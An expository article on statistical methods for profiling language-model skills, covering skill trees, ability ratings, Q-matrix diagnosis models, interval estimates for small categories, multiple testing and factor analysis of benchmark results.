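Someone who draws up a flat list of skills has to decide how narrow the skills should be. "Algebra" may hide a strength in linear equations and a weakness in polynomials, while very narrow skills have too few items. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, kept all levels at once by arranging the items in a tree:

1. A language model describes the capability that each item requires, without mentioning the item's particular content.
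2. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers, gives similar descriptions similar lists of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the items into groups with similar numbers, then splits each group again until only single items are left.
4. Working back up from the single items, a language model describes each group in words that cover all the groups below it.

A program then searches the tree for weaknesses, starting at the top. For each group, it tests whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user sets. If it is, and all the group's large enough subgroups are also below the threshold, the program reports the group as a weakness. Otherwise, it looks further down the tree. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric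 relationships with trigonometry.

These are raw accuracies, and the threshold isn't adjusted for how hard each group of items is. The program also runs many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when choosing the threshold.

The team tested EvalTree on made-up results for a fictional model with ten planted weaknesses, and it generally recovered them better than two earlier methods did. In another test, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on new problems that targeted the weaknesses EvalTree had found. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did after the same amount of training on general mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the groups are useful, though practice on hard topics might help a model even if it was no weaker at them than other models were.

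One apparent weakness came from how replies were judged. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies, EvalTree grouped some requests under the description of inclusive and ethical communication "across diverse and sensitive contexts". GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below two much smaller models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, on these requests. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, so the ranking reflected voters' preferences rather than the skill described.

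### Ratings of how much an item demands

Adding two small numbers and solving an olympiad problem both take quantitative reasoning, so a label that names only the skill doesn't distinguish them. ADeLe, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, also records how much of each skill an item requires. It rates each item from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess. Each level of a scale has a written description and three example items.

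GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks on the scales. To estimate how much natural science Llama-3.1-405B knows, the team grouped items by their natural science level. They kept only items rated no higher than that level on any other scale. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of right answers at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which was 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B.

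Unlike an ability estimate from item response theory, this number does not depend on which other models took the test. It also hardly depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Llama correctly answered 62% of the items behind this curve. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 item, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but the estimate would still be 4.3.

The curves do not separate the abilities completely. An item rated 4 for both natural science and logic counts towards both curves, so a model's poor logic can lower its estimate for science. Some of the ratings are also correlated. For example, items that demand a lot of abstraction tend to demand a lot of logic.

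In the resulting profiles, knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. Models trained to write out long reasoning before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, were stronger in logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, in understanding other minds. That last result comes from only about 300 items.

The team checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of five people, who first rated a sample of items separately and then agreed on a consensus. Agreement between GPT-4o and the consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Using the ratings, a statistical program could also predict fairly well which items a model would get right, including items from tasks the program had not trained on. This is evidence that the ratings describe what makes items hard, but it gives little reason to prefer these 18 scales to others, since six of them predicted almost as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team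 later wrote that the initial choice of abilities is not very important as long as analysts test how well those abilities predict performance.

### Q-matrices and diagnosis models

Once someone has decided which skills each item requires, the decisions fit into a table called a Q-matrix. It has a row for each item and a column for each skill, with 1 where the item needs the skill and 0 where it does not. For four of the fictional items, it might look like this:

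| Item | Deduction | Arithmetic | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A cognitive diagnosis model combines the Q-matrix with the response matrix to estimate how well each test-taker has mastered each skill. Model X solved S1 and failed S2, so it solved one of two spatial items by the author's labels. With this Q-matrix, X may have the spatial skill but have failed S2 because it lacks the arithmetic skill, and its answers to the arithmetic items help determine whether that is so. DINA, a classic model of this type, treats each skill as either mastered or not and assumes that an item requires all of its listed skills.

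*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) applied a more flexible version to language models. It used the results of 3,811 models on 9,523 items from five benchmarks: BBH, MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MuSR (long stories that take several steps of reasoning) and IFEval (instructions such as keeping to a word limit).

GPT-4o-mini read each item and named two to four skills, each in a phrase of five to ten words. The team told it not to use general labels such as "logical reasoning" or "problem solving", so no single entry shows whether a model is good at deduction. This step produced 13,276 different phrases.

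**Clustering.** An embedding model turned the phrases into numbers, and a clustering algorithm merged them into 100 groups. Each group counts as one skill.

In the Q-matrix, an item gets a 1 for a skill if at least one of its phrases is in that skill's group. The average item needs about 1.5 skills, and 36 of the 100 skills have fewer than ten items.

**Estimating mastery.** The chance that a model gets an item right is

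P = sigmoid( f( α(θ − d) ⊙ q ) )

Here θ lists the model's mastery of each skill, between 0 and 1, and d lists the item's difficulty on each skill. α is the item's discrimination, and q is its row of the Q-matrix. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, f is a small neural network that turns the resulting list into one number, and the sigmoid is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model.

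Suppose there are only three skills and an item needs the first and third, so q = (1, 0, 1). Let θ = (0.8, 0.5, 0.3), d = (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) and α = 0.5. Then

- θ − d = (0.4, −0.1, −0.2)
- α(θ − d) = (0.2, −0.05, −0.1)
- α(θ − d) ⊙ q = (0.2, 0, −0.1)

The middle 0 means that mastery of the second skill doesn't affect this item. The model is above the item's difficulty on the first skill and below it on the third, and f determines how the two combine.

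All the weights in f are zero or positive, and the functions between its layers never decrease, so raising a mastery level never lowers the predicted chance of success. Without these constraints, training could produce a skill for which a high mastery level meant poor performance.

Arda and colleagues use two items to show that skills can combine in different ways. On a BBH problem about people trading books, 74% of the models that had mastered both listed skills answered correctly, compared with 33% and 22% of those that had mastered only one or the other. On an IFEval item that also listed two skills, models that had mastered only the first were right 97% of the time, so the second was hardly necessary.

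To check the Q-matrix, three annotators with engineering degrees judged, for each of 780 pairs of an item and an assigned skill, whether the item required the skill. A majority accepted 652 pairs (83.6%). The annotators saw revised versions of the skill names. They judged only the skills listed for each item, so the check could not reveal skills missing from the Q-matrix.

### Why dimensions without names can rotate

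An analyst can also estimate several abilities without naming them. IRTNet, which Arda and colleagues used for comparison, describes each language model with hundreds of numbers, and training determines what each number stands for. The team trained SkillEval and IRTNet repeatedly from different random starting points. SkillEval's estimates for a given skill correlated 0.96 between runs on average, while the corresponding correlation for IRTNet was about 0.

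A simplified, two-dimensional version shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance of a right answer depends on the model's first ability times the item's first weight, plus the model's second ability times the item's second weight. For a model with abilities (3, 1) and an item with weights (2, 1), the sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

Rotating all the abilities and weights by a quarter-turn changes (x, y) into (−y, x). The abilities become (−1, 3) and the weights become (−1, 2), but the sum is still (−1) × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 7. Rotating by any other angle also leaves the sum unchanged, for every model and every item. The predictions are therefore identical, even though this model's first ability has changed from 3 to −1. No amount of data can show which version is right, and different training runs can produce different versions.

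A Q-matrix takes away this freedom. For example, an item that needs only the first skill might have weights (2, 0). A quarter-turn would change them to (0, 2), and the item would then depend only on the second skill, which contradicts its row in the Q-matrix.

Rotation explains only part of IRTNet's instability. When the team rotated each run to match another as closely as possible, the average correlation rose to 0.43 for the 232-dimension version but only to 0.10 for the 1,024-dimension version. With 1,024 dimensions, the answers probably leave much more than the rotation undetermined.

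### What the profiles predict

Tying each item to a few named skills makes predictions slightly worse. Arda and colleagues hid all the answers to a fifth of the items and measured the AUC of each system's predictions. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. SkillEval, which ties items to named skills, reached 72.2%, compared with 75.4% for IRTNet.

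When the team instead hid individual answers and left some results visible for every item, a two-parameter IRT model with a single ability had an AUC of 86.2%, against 81.7% for each of the other two. This suggests that knowing how hard an item is matters more for prediction than knowing a model's skills in detail. It doesn't show that one ability is enough, because the IRT model could estimate each item's difficulty directly from other models' answers, while SkillEval had to infer it from the item's text.

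A test with 200 new models supports the same conclusion. SkillEval assigns each new model the average profile before using any of its answers. Predictions from that profile had an average AUC of 68.2% within each model's results, compared with 69.3% after 7,618 answers from the model. A model's own profile was thus barely better than the average one at predicting which items the model would get right. The answers did improve predictions of overall scores, reducing the typical error from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

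The profiles were more useful for choosing between models. For each hidden item, the team picked the model with the highest predicted chance of success. The chosen models answered correctly 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% when the strongest model answered every item and 63.1% when IRTNet was used to choose. The advantage depended on training data from the same benchmarks. When the team left MuSR and IFEval out of training, the AUC on their items was 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

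Arda and colleagues also used the profiles to study instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a base model to follow requests instead of just continuing a text. They compared 81 base models with their tuned versions on all 100 skills. At the usual 5% significance level, about five of the 100 comparisons would look significant even if tuning had no effect, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons.

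Of the fourteen skills that passed, eleven had improved, mostly ones related to following instructions, and three had declined by at most 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is what one would hope to see, but much of it was visible without a skill profile. When the team grouped the skills by benchmark, the largest change was in IFEval, which tests instruction following. The profile mainly adds detail about which kinds of instructions the model got better at following.

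### A profile of mathematical ability

In *Beyond Scores* (April 2026), Zhang, Gong and colleagues used the same family of neural diagnosis models but gave human experts more say over the skills. They settled on 35 mathematical abilities: 22 areas of knowledge, such as polynomials, and 13 ways of thinking, such as finding errors. Experts reviewed the full list. A language model then labeled each item with the abilities it requires, and experts checked a random 10% of the labels.

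The team tested 41 models on three sets of mathematics questions and estimated their abilities separately from each set. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten items in every set. For 14 of those 19, the estimates from each pair of sets correlated above 0.5. This is a harder test than SkillEval's retraining because the questions differed between sets. But the correlations don't show that the abilities are distinct. A model that is good at mathematics in general will rank high on most of them in every set, and that alone could produce such correlations.

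Zhang and colleagues also predicted answers to unseen items, with an average AUC above 81% within a question set and between 77% and 81% across sets. They compared this with 50% for an IRT model with one ability. But they gave every unseen item the same difficulty, so the one-ability model predicted the same chance of success on all of them, which guarantees an AUC of 50%. The 35-ability model could do better simply because some abilities are hard for all models and the Q-matrix shows which items need them. Comparing its predictions with those from the average profile of the 41 models would show how much each model's own profile contributed.

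### Are the skill names right?

If someone swapped the names of two SkillEval skills, "quadratic formula" and "word count constraints", every mastery estimate and prediction would stay the same, and so would the correlation of 0.96 between training runs, because the calculation doesn't use the names. Of SkillEval's main checks, only the one done by annotators would reveal the swap.

A Q-matrix column that groups the wrong items together is a subtler problem. The estimates would change, but they could still be stable because every training run uses the same Q-matrix. A stable and readable profile therefore shows that the calculation is repeatable, but what its entries mean depends on whether GPT-4o-mini and the clustering algorithm sorted the items correctly.

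Some examples in *SkillEval* seem to fit their skill names poorly. The skill "truthfulness of nested statements" covers 1,880 items, nearly a fifth of the total. One example, a chain of people who each say whether the previous person lies, suits the name well, but another comes from a task about judging what caused an event. A low estimate for this skill could reflect trouble with either. One of the examples for "quadratic formula" asks when √(√(x² − 16) − 3) is defined, which can be answered without the formula because x² only has to be at least 25.

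The names also depend on whether the language model is given a reference solution. Arda and colleagues repeated the naming step for 2,470 mathematics and science items, with and without one. The two sets of names had an overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical wording. Two runs without the solution had an overlap of 0.73, so random variation accounts for only part of the difference. Another language model compared the two sets and rated neither clearly better overall, so it is hard to say which should define the skills.

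Predictive performance doesn't show how many skills to use either. The team tried seven numbers of skills between 50 and 500, and the AUC on unseen items stayed between 71.6% and 72.1%. A profile with 50 skills would describe the same model very differently from one with 500, but these results give no reason to prefer one to the other.

The most informative check was whether skill estimates add information beyond simpler scores. For each of 41 skills with enough hidden items, the team tested whether models with higher estimated mastery did better on those items than their other scores would suggest. Controlling for overall accuracy, the average correlation was 0.35. It was still 0.22 when the team shuffled the hidden items among the skills within each benchmark, so much of the correlation did not depend on the particular skills. Controlling for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, the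 correlation was 0.135, compared with roughly zero for shuffled items. Controlling for accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 subtasks, it was only 0.021.

The named skills added almost nothing to the scores on existing subtasks. One likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini was given the benchmark and subtask names along with each item, so its skill names may partly restate those labels in more specific wording. The skill names may still be accurate, because a subtask can correspond closely to a skill, and some of the 41 skills had as few as ten hidden items. But so far there is little evidence that the 100-skill profile reveals strengths and weaknesses that the subtask scores miss.

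## How many items and models does a claim about a category need?

Thirty-six of SkillEval's 100 skills have fewer than ten items each. Whether that is too few depends on the claim. A single item can be enough to show that a model is able to do something at least once. For example, if a model writes a correct proof of an open mathematical problem, it has shown this even if it fails at later attempts. A right answer to a multiple-choice question is much weaker evidence, because it may be a lucky guess.

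Failures are weaker evidence. A model that solves 10% of problems of some kind will still fail 30 in a row about 4% of the time. The number of attempts per problem also matters. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, so "it can solve this" can be true of a model that fails nearly every time.

To calculate a model's success rate, we need to know how many problems it was given. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Each correct proof among the rest is a success, and no statistics are needed to show that. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated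 math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

With 4,000 problems, the margin of error from chance is under one percentage point. It is much less certain what the figure counts, because TechSpot describes the 372 as groups of results, and "progress" includes partial solutions. The rate also depends on how the 4,000 problems were chosen, since an easier selection would have produced a higher one. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the rate doesn't mainly reflect large numbers of retries. How good the rate is depends on the difficulty of the problems, as 9% is extraordinary for problems that mathematicians had left open but would be poor on a school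 exam.

A list of solved problems shows that a model can solve some problems of that kind, but not how often it succeeds, unless the number it attempted is also reported. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten earlier results, and Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out on his blog that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without solving. Fixing the set of problems in advance avoids this. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted all ten problems of a challenge called First Proof. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five attempts were probably correct, and the company had changed its mind about another that it first thought was right. This gives a success rate, but five out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Epoch AI, a research group, also built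 a fixed collection of open problems for this reason. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes existing results as an "existence proof" and says the collection can provide a "denominator".

### Thirty items per category

Claims about a category are claims about rates, usually estimated from far fewer than 4,000 items. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on 150 multiple-choice questions about Arabic, 30 each on spelling, syntax, morphology (how words are formed), grammar and reading comprehension. Yehia-7B, which tied for the best overall score, got 86.7% in spelling and 53.3% in syntax. Zbib and colleagues took this 33-point gap as a sign of "asymmetric skill development".

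In items, the scores are 26 and 16 out of 30. A 95% interval shows how precisely they pin down the model's accuracy on questions of the same kind. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, gives the two ends of the range for k right answers out of n:

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

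The interval runs from 70% to 95% for spelling and from 36% to 70% for syntax. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails when a category is small and the score is extreme. If a model answers all 30 items correctly, that formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that 30 items can prove the model never errs. Wilson's formula gives 89% to 100%.

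The two intervals for Yehia-7B barely fail to overlap. If Zbib and colleagues had picked spelling and syntax in advance, that would be fairly good evidence of a real difference, since chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. But these are the model's best and worst categories out of five, and the best and worst of five scores will differ even if the model is equally good at all five.

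Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of five categories. With 30 items per category, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or 8.4 points. The highest and lowest of the five scores differ on average by about 2.3 standard deviations, or about 19 points. The table below repeats the calculation for larger categories. Its last column gives the true gap that a standard test would detect 80% of the time between two categories chosen in advance.

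| Items per category | 95% margin for one category | Average gap between best and worst of five, by luck alone | Gap a test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 points | 19 points | 33 points |
| 100 | ±9 | 11 | 18 |
| 300 | ±5 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | 3 | 6 |

All these figures shrink with the square root of the number of items, so halving them takes four times as many items. Detecting a ten-point difference between two categories takes about 300 items in each.

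The published scores of all 35 models look much like the first row. On average, a model's best category was 22 points above its worst. If every model had been equally good at all five categories, chance alone would have produced an average gap of about 21 points. Some models may still have uneven abilities, and the average is uncertain because many of the 35 are versions of the same few base models. But 30 items per category are too few to show the unevenness that Zbib and colleagues describe.

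They also found that syntax scores correlate only weakly with other categories' scores (between 0.13 and 0.40), and inferred that syntax relies on "distinct mechanisms". But the syntax scores vary little between models, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with 14 for spelling. Chance could account for most of that variation, and chance variation in one category doesn't correlate with ability in another. A short category can therefore look like a separate skill only because its scores are noisy.

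### The most striking result out of many

Yehia-7B's gap is still larger than average. In a test of all five scores together, a model with equal ability in every category would show differences this large about 3% of the time. That would be moderately convincing if Yehia-7B were the only model in the study, but among 35 such models, about one would show differences this large by luck.

The widest gap in the study, 40 points, belongs to another version of the same model, Yehia-7B-SFT-Reasoning, which scored 36.7% in syntax. This gap isn't strong evidence of a weakness in syntax, because the widest gap among 35 independent models would average in the high 30s even if they were all equally good at everything.

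Searching for odd results has the same effect when the categories are difficulty levels. Three annotators rated each AraLingBench item as easy, medium or hard. Zbib and colleagues single out Qwen3-8B-Base, which got 73.1% of the hard items right (19 of 26) but only 50.0% of the medium ones (37 of 74), and they suggest that memorised patterns may help on hard items. That explanation may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it, because a difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, or in one or two of 35 models.

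Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. Five categories make ten pairs, so 35 models allow 350 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about 17 of them would look significant even if no model had real strengths or weaknesses. The Bonferroni correction, which Arda and colleagues applied to SkillEval's 100 skills, would lower the threshold here to 0.05/350, or about 0.00014. With 30 items per category, only very large differences could pass. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences instead of trying to prevent every one.

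An analyst can also avoid most of the problem by specifying the comparison before seeing any results. If she doesn't know what to look for, she can search half the items for patterns and test what she finds on the other half. In a category of 30 items, that leaves only 15 for each step, which is hardly enough.

Some of Yehia-7B's gap also arises because these syntax items were harder for models in general. The 35 models averaged 58% in spelling and 49% in syntax. The crude adjustment from row and column averages predicts about 77% and 68% for Yehia-7B. This leaves 24 points of its gap unexplained, or about two standard errors, before allowing for the fact that the best and worst categories were chosen for comparison.

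Human ratings of difficulty are a poor substitute for this adjustment. In AraLingBench, the median model got 58% of easy items right, 50% of medium ones and 54% of hard ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the question writers' ratings in the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond were also only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 models. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 announcement of a publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, adds that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for those models. We should therefore expect an ordinary model to score lower in chemistry than in physics on this test.

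### Why extreme scores shrink on retesting

If Yehia-7B were tested on 150 new questions of the same kinds, its spelling score would probably fall and its syntax score would probably rise, because of regression to the mean. A very high or very low score usually reflects some luck as well as ability, and the luck doesn't carry over to new questions.

How much the scores shrink depends on how much of the variation between categories is real:

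expected new score = average + (real variance / (real variance + chance variance)) × (old score − average)

Yehia-7B's average is 74%, and the standard deviation due to chance is about 8 points. If its true accuracies vary across categories with a standard deviation of 5 points, then 25 / (25 + 64), or 28%, of a category's difference from the average should remain on new items. The expected new scores are about 78% in spelling and 68% in syntax. With 300 items per category, about 80% of the difference would remain.

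If a developer finds the category where a model scores worst, trains the model on similar problems and tests it again on new items, the score will tend to rise even if the training did nothing. To find out whether the training worked, the developer has to compare the model with a copy that received the same amount of other training.

### More runs of the same items

Many models generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces this variation. Whether that makes the result more trustworthy depends on whether the analyst wants to measure what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

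The difference follows from two sources of variance. Let B be the variance between items, which is large if the model almost always solves some items and almost never solves others. Let W be the variance within items, which is large if the model wavers on each one. With n items and k runs, the standard errors are

- benchmark accuracy: √(W / (nk))
- generalized accuracy: √((B + W/k) / n)

With 30 items, an accuracy of 70%, B = 0.15 and W = 0.06, the standard error after one run is 4.5 points for benchmark accuracy and 8.4 for generalized accuracy. Ten runs give 300 answers but still cover only 30 items, so they reduce the first error to 1.4 points but the second only to 7.2. No number of runs can bring the second below 7.1. A claim that a model is good at syntax, rather than just at these 30 questions, depends on generalized accuracy, so more runs do little to support it.

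NIST shows that the split between the two variances can also be informative. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: Penguins in a Table, which consists of word problems about small tables, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each question in Penguins in a Table than on Formal Fallacies, but their success varied more from one question to another. Their errors on the table problems therefore come more from particular questions that they reliably fail, and someone could read those questions to look for a common cause. On Formal Fallacies, a wrong answer is more likely to become right on the next run.

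NIST recommends estimating such quantities with generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models related to the Rasch model. These methods treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. On GPQA-Diamond, they gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did. The gain depends on extra assumptions about the data, which NIST stresses that evaluators should check and disclose. NIST notes that two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

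### Items that share a passage or a template

The intervals so far assume that each item is an independent draw from the category. Items about the same passage break this assumption, because a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to fail all of them. Items made by changing the names and numbers in one template also break it. *Enough is enough*, an essay on the diminishing returns of larger benchmarks, illustrates this with a zoology test, where the information from a thousand questions adds up in full only if each question is independent of the others.

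A standard formula gives the number of independent items that a clustered set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of items in each cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on items in the same cluster. Thirty questions, five on each of six passages, with a correlation of 0.5, count as 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10 independent questions. A score of 86.7% would then have an interval of about 56% to 97%, instead of 70% to 95%. If the correlation were 1, the four crate puzzles in the fictional table would count as one item.

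Analysts can estimate the correlation from the results, or calculate the error from the cluster averages. Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Six passages are too few to give a reliable error estimate, and adding new passages helps more than adding questions about the existing ones.

### Two models on the same items

Comparing two models in one category takes fewer items than comparing two categories for one model, because both models can answer the same questions. Suppose model A gets 150 of 200 items right and model B gets 138. If each had taken a different set of 200 items, the standard error of the gap of 6 percentage points would be 4.5 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

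If both models took the same items, those that both solved or both failed cancel out of the gap. Say A alone solved 20 of the 200 items and B alone solved 8. The standard error of the gap is √(28 − 12²/200) / 200, or 2.6 points, so the 6-point gap is now 2.3 standard errors. By McNemar's test, luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time.

Pairing helps because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 81 of the 200 items, and pairing would make no difference. Published averages don't show how often the models disagreed, so outsiders need item-level results to do this calculation. Pairing also doesn't help compare Yehia-7B's spelling and syntax scores, which come from different questions. To compare skills this way, the test's author would have to write matched items, as Pashby did with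 kinship problems.

### How many models?

More items make a model's score in a category more precise, but analysts also need results from other models to know what an ordinary model would score there. Without them, nobody can tell whether a high score reflects a strength or an easy category. Item response theory requires other models' results on every item.

The Rasch model estimates an item's difficulty most precisely when the abilities of all the AI models are known and each has a 50% chance of solving the item. Even then, the standard error of the difficulty is 2/√N for N AI models. With 12 models, the 95% margin is about ±1.1 units on the ability scale, so if an average model has a 50% chance of solving an item, the estimate of that chance could be anywhere from 24% to 76%. With 100 models the range narrows to 40–60%, and with 1,000 to 47–53%. Estimating discrimination as well takes still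 more data. If every model solves an item, its difficulty has no finite estimate, because a lower difficulty always fits the results slightly better.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses item difficulties estimated from 12 models. The authors re-estimated the difficulties with one model left out at a time and concluded that 12 models were enough because the estimates were stable. This check is too easy to pass because each new estimate shares 11 models with the original. Even if every answer were a coin toss and all items were equally hard, the number of models that got each item right would correlate about 0.96 between the 11 models and all 12. The check can show whether one unusual model dominates the results, but testing whether 12 models are enough would require comparing estimates from two separate groups of models.

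Single best estimates don't show this uncertainty. *Lost in Benchmarks?* used a neural network to fit a four-parameter model to the answers of 12 AI models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) criticises the reporting of such results without calibrated ranges and adds a method for calculating those ranges.

The largest test of these tools so far is by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took realistic item properties and abilities from six widely used benchmarks, and then generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could measure how far each estimate was off. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four tools:

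- marginal maximum likelihood, which looks for the item properties that make the observed answers most probable, averaged over the possible abilities
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values to show how uncertain they are
- variational inference, which replaces that slow process with a simpler approximation
- the neural network method from *Lost in Benchmarks?*

Classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation. A benchmark may have thousands of items but only a few dozen models, which may form one cluster of small, weak models and another of large, strong ones. If all the strong models solve an item and all the weak ones fail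 it, its difficulty could lie anywhere in the gap between the clusters. These results came from simulated answers that followed the IRT formulas exactly. Estimates from real answers may well be worse, because real answers deviate from the formulas, as the reversals between Phi and DeepSeek showed.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) avoids the shortage of data by using the results of 1,000 models on all 14,042 MMLU items, about 14 million answers. It argues that with so many models per item, the data influence the results more than the analysis's starting assumptions do. However, the 1,000 models come from a handful of families, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and related models tend to make similar mistakes. The formula for clustered items applies to models too. Nine families of about 111 models each, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, would provide about as much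 information as 83 independent models.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026) similarly point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that running the same model again can reduce noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker. Extra items don't make up for a narrow choice of models either. If all 12 models in a study were weak at spatial reasoning, every spatial item would look hard, and an ordinary model tested later would seem unusually good at it. Adding another thousand spatial items would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

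Takayama and Shimizu propose getting more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to the right answer option, which some systems report. A probability of 0.55 or 0.99 is more informative than a score of 1 for a correct answer. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the estimates of item properties more efficiently than adding models with right-or-wrong results. The method assumes that a model's probability of answering correctly immediately matches its chance of success in an ordinary test. This is doubtful for models that write out their reasoning first, and for some of those the probabilities are not available.

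## Do the categories of a test correspond to separate abilities?

Even if a model scores higher in mathematics than in chemistry, the two categories may not measure separate abilities. If the models that do well in mathematics are nearly always the ones that do well in chemistry, a single dimension may describe both. Larger samples make each score more precise, but they don't test whether the abilities are separate. The usual test is factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence.

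### How factor analysis works

The simplest version assumes that every category score combines one general factor with a remainder that belongs to that category alone:

score in category i = λᵢ × g + eᵢ

Here g is the model's position on the factor. The category's loading, λᵢ (lambda), measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor, and eᵢ is the remainder, which includes chance. If the scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two categories equals the product of their loadings.

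Suppose an analyst tests many models and finds correlations of 0.72 between deduction and arithmetic, 0.63 between deduction and spatial reasoning, and 0.56 between arithmetic and spatial reasoning. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 on deduction, 0.8 on arithmetic and 0.7 on spatial reasoning reproduces all three, because each correlation is the product of two loadings (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for example). Squaring a loading gives the share of that category's variance the factor explains, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% overall.

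This is a weak test, because three loadings can fit most sets of three positive correlations. A fourth category makes the test stricter. If planning correlates 0.54 with deduction and 0.48 with arithmetic, its loading must be 0.6, and its correlation with spatial reasoning should be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the analyst finds 0.70 instead, the general factor leaves 0.28 unexplained, and she would add another factor that planning and spatial reasoning share.

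Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then another that captures the most of the remaining variance. Unlike factor analysis, it has no term for variance specific to one category. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the effects of a benchmark's odd wording or output format can therefore end up in the dimensions interpreted as abilities. With either method, analysts often decide how many dimensions to keep by parallel analysis, which compares each dimension with those produced from a table of random numbers of the same size.

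### One dominant factor

Studies of language models regularly find that one dimension explains far more of the variance in results than any other. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) built WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks, and found that one component explained almost 70% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

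So a model that does well on one of these benchmarks will probably do well on the rest. But the benchmarks may still measure more than one ability. For example, ten benchmarks could measure two abilities, five benchmarks for each, with correlations of 0.83 between benchmarks for the same ability and 0.66 between benchmarks for different abilities. The largest component would account for 76% of the variance, even though the two abilities correlate only 0.8. The component that separates them would account for 10%, which is no more than the average component of ten columns of random numbers, so parallel analysis in its original form would discard it.

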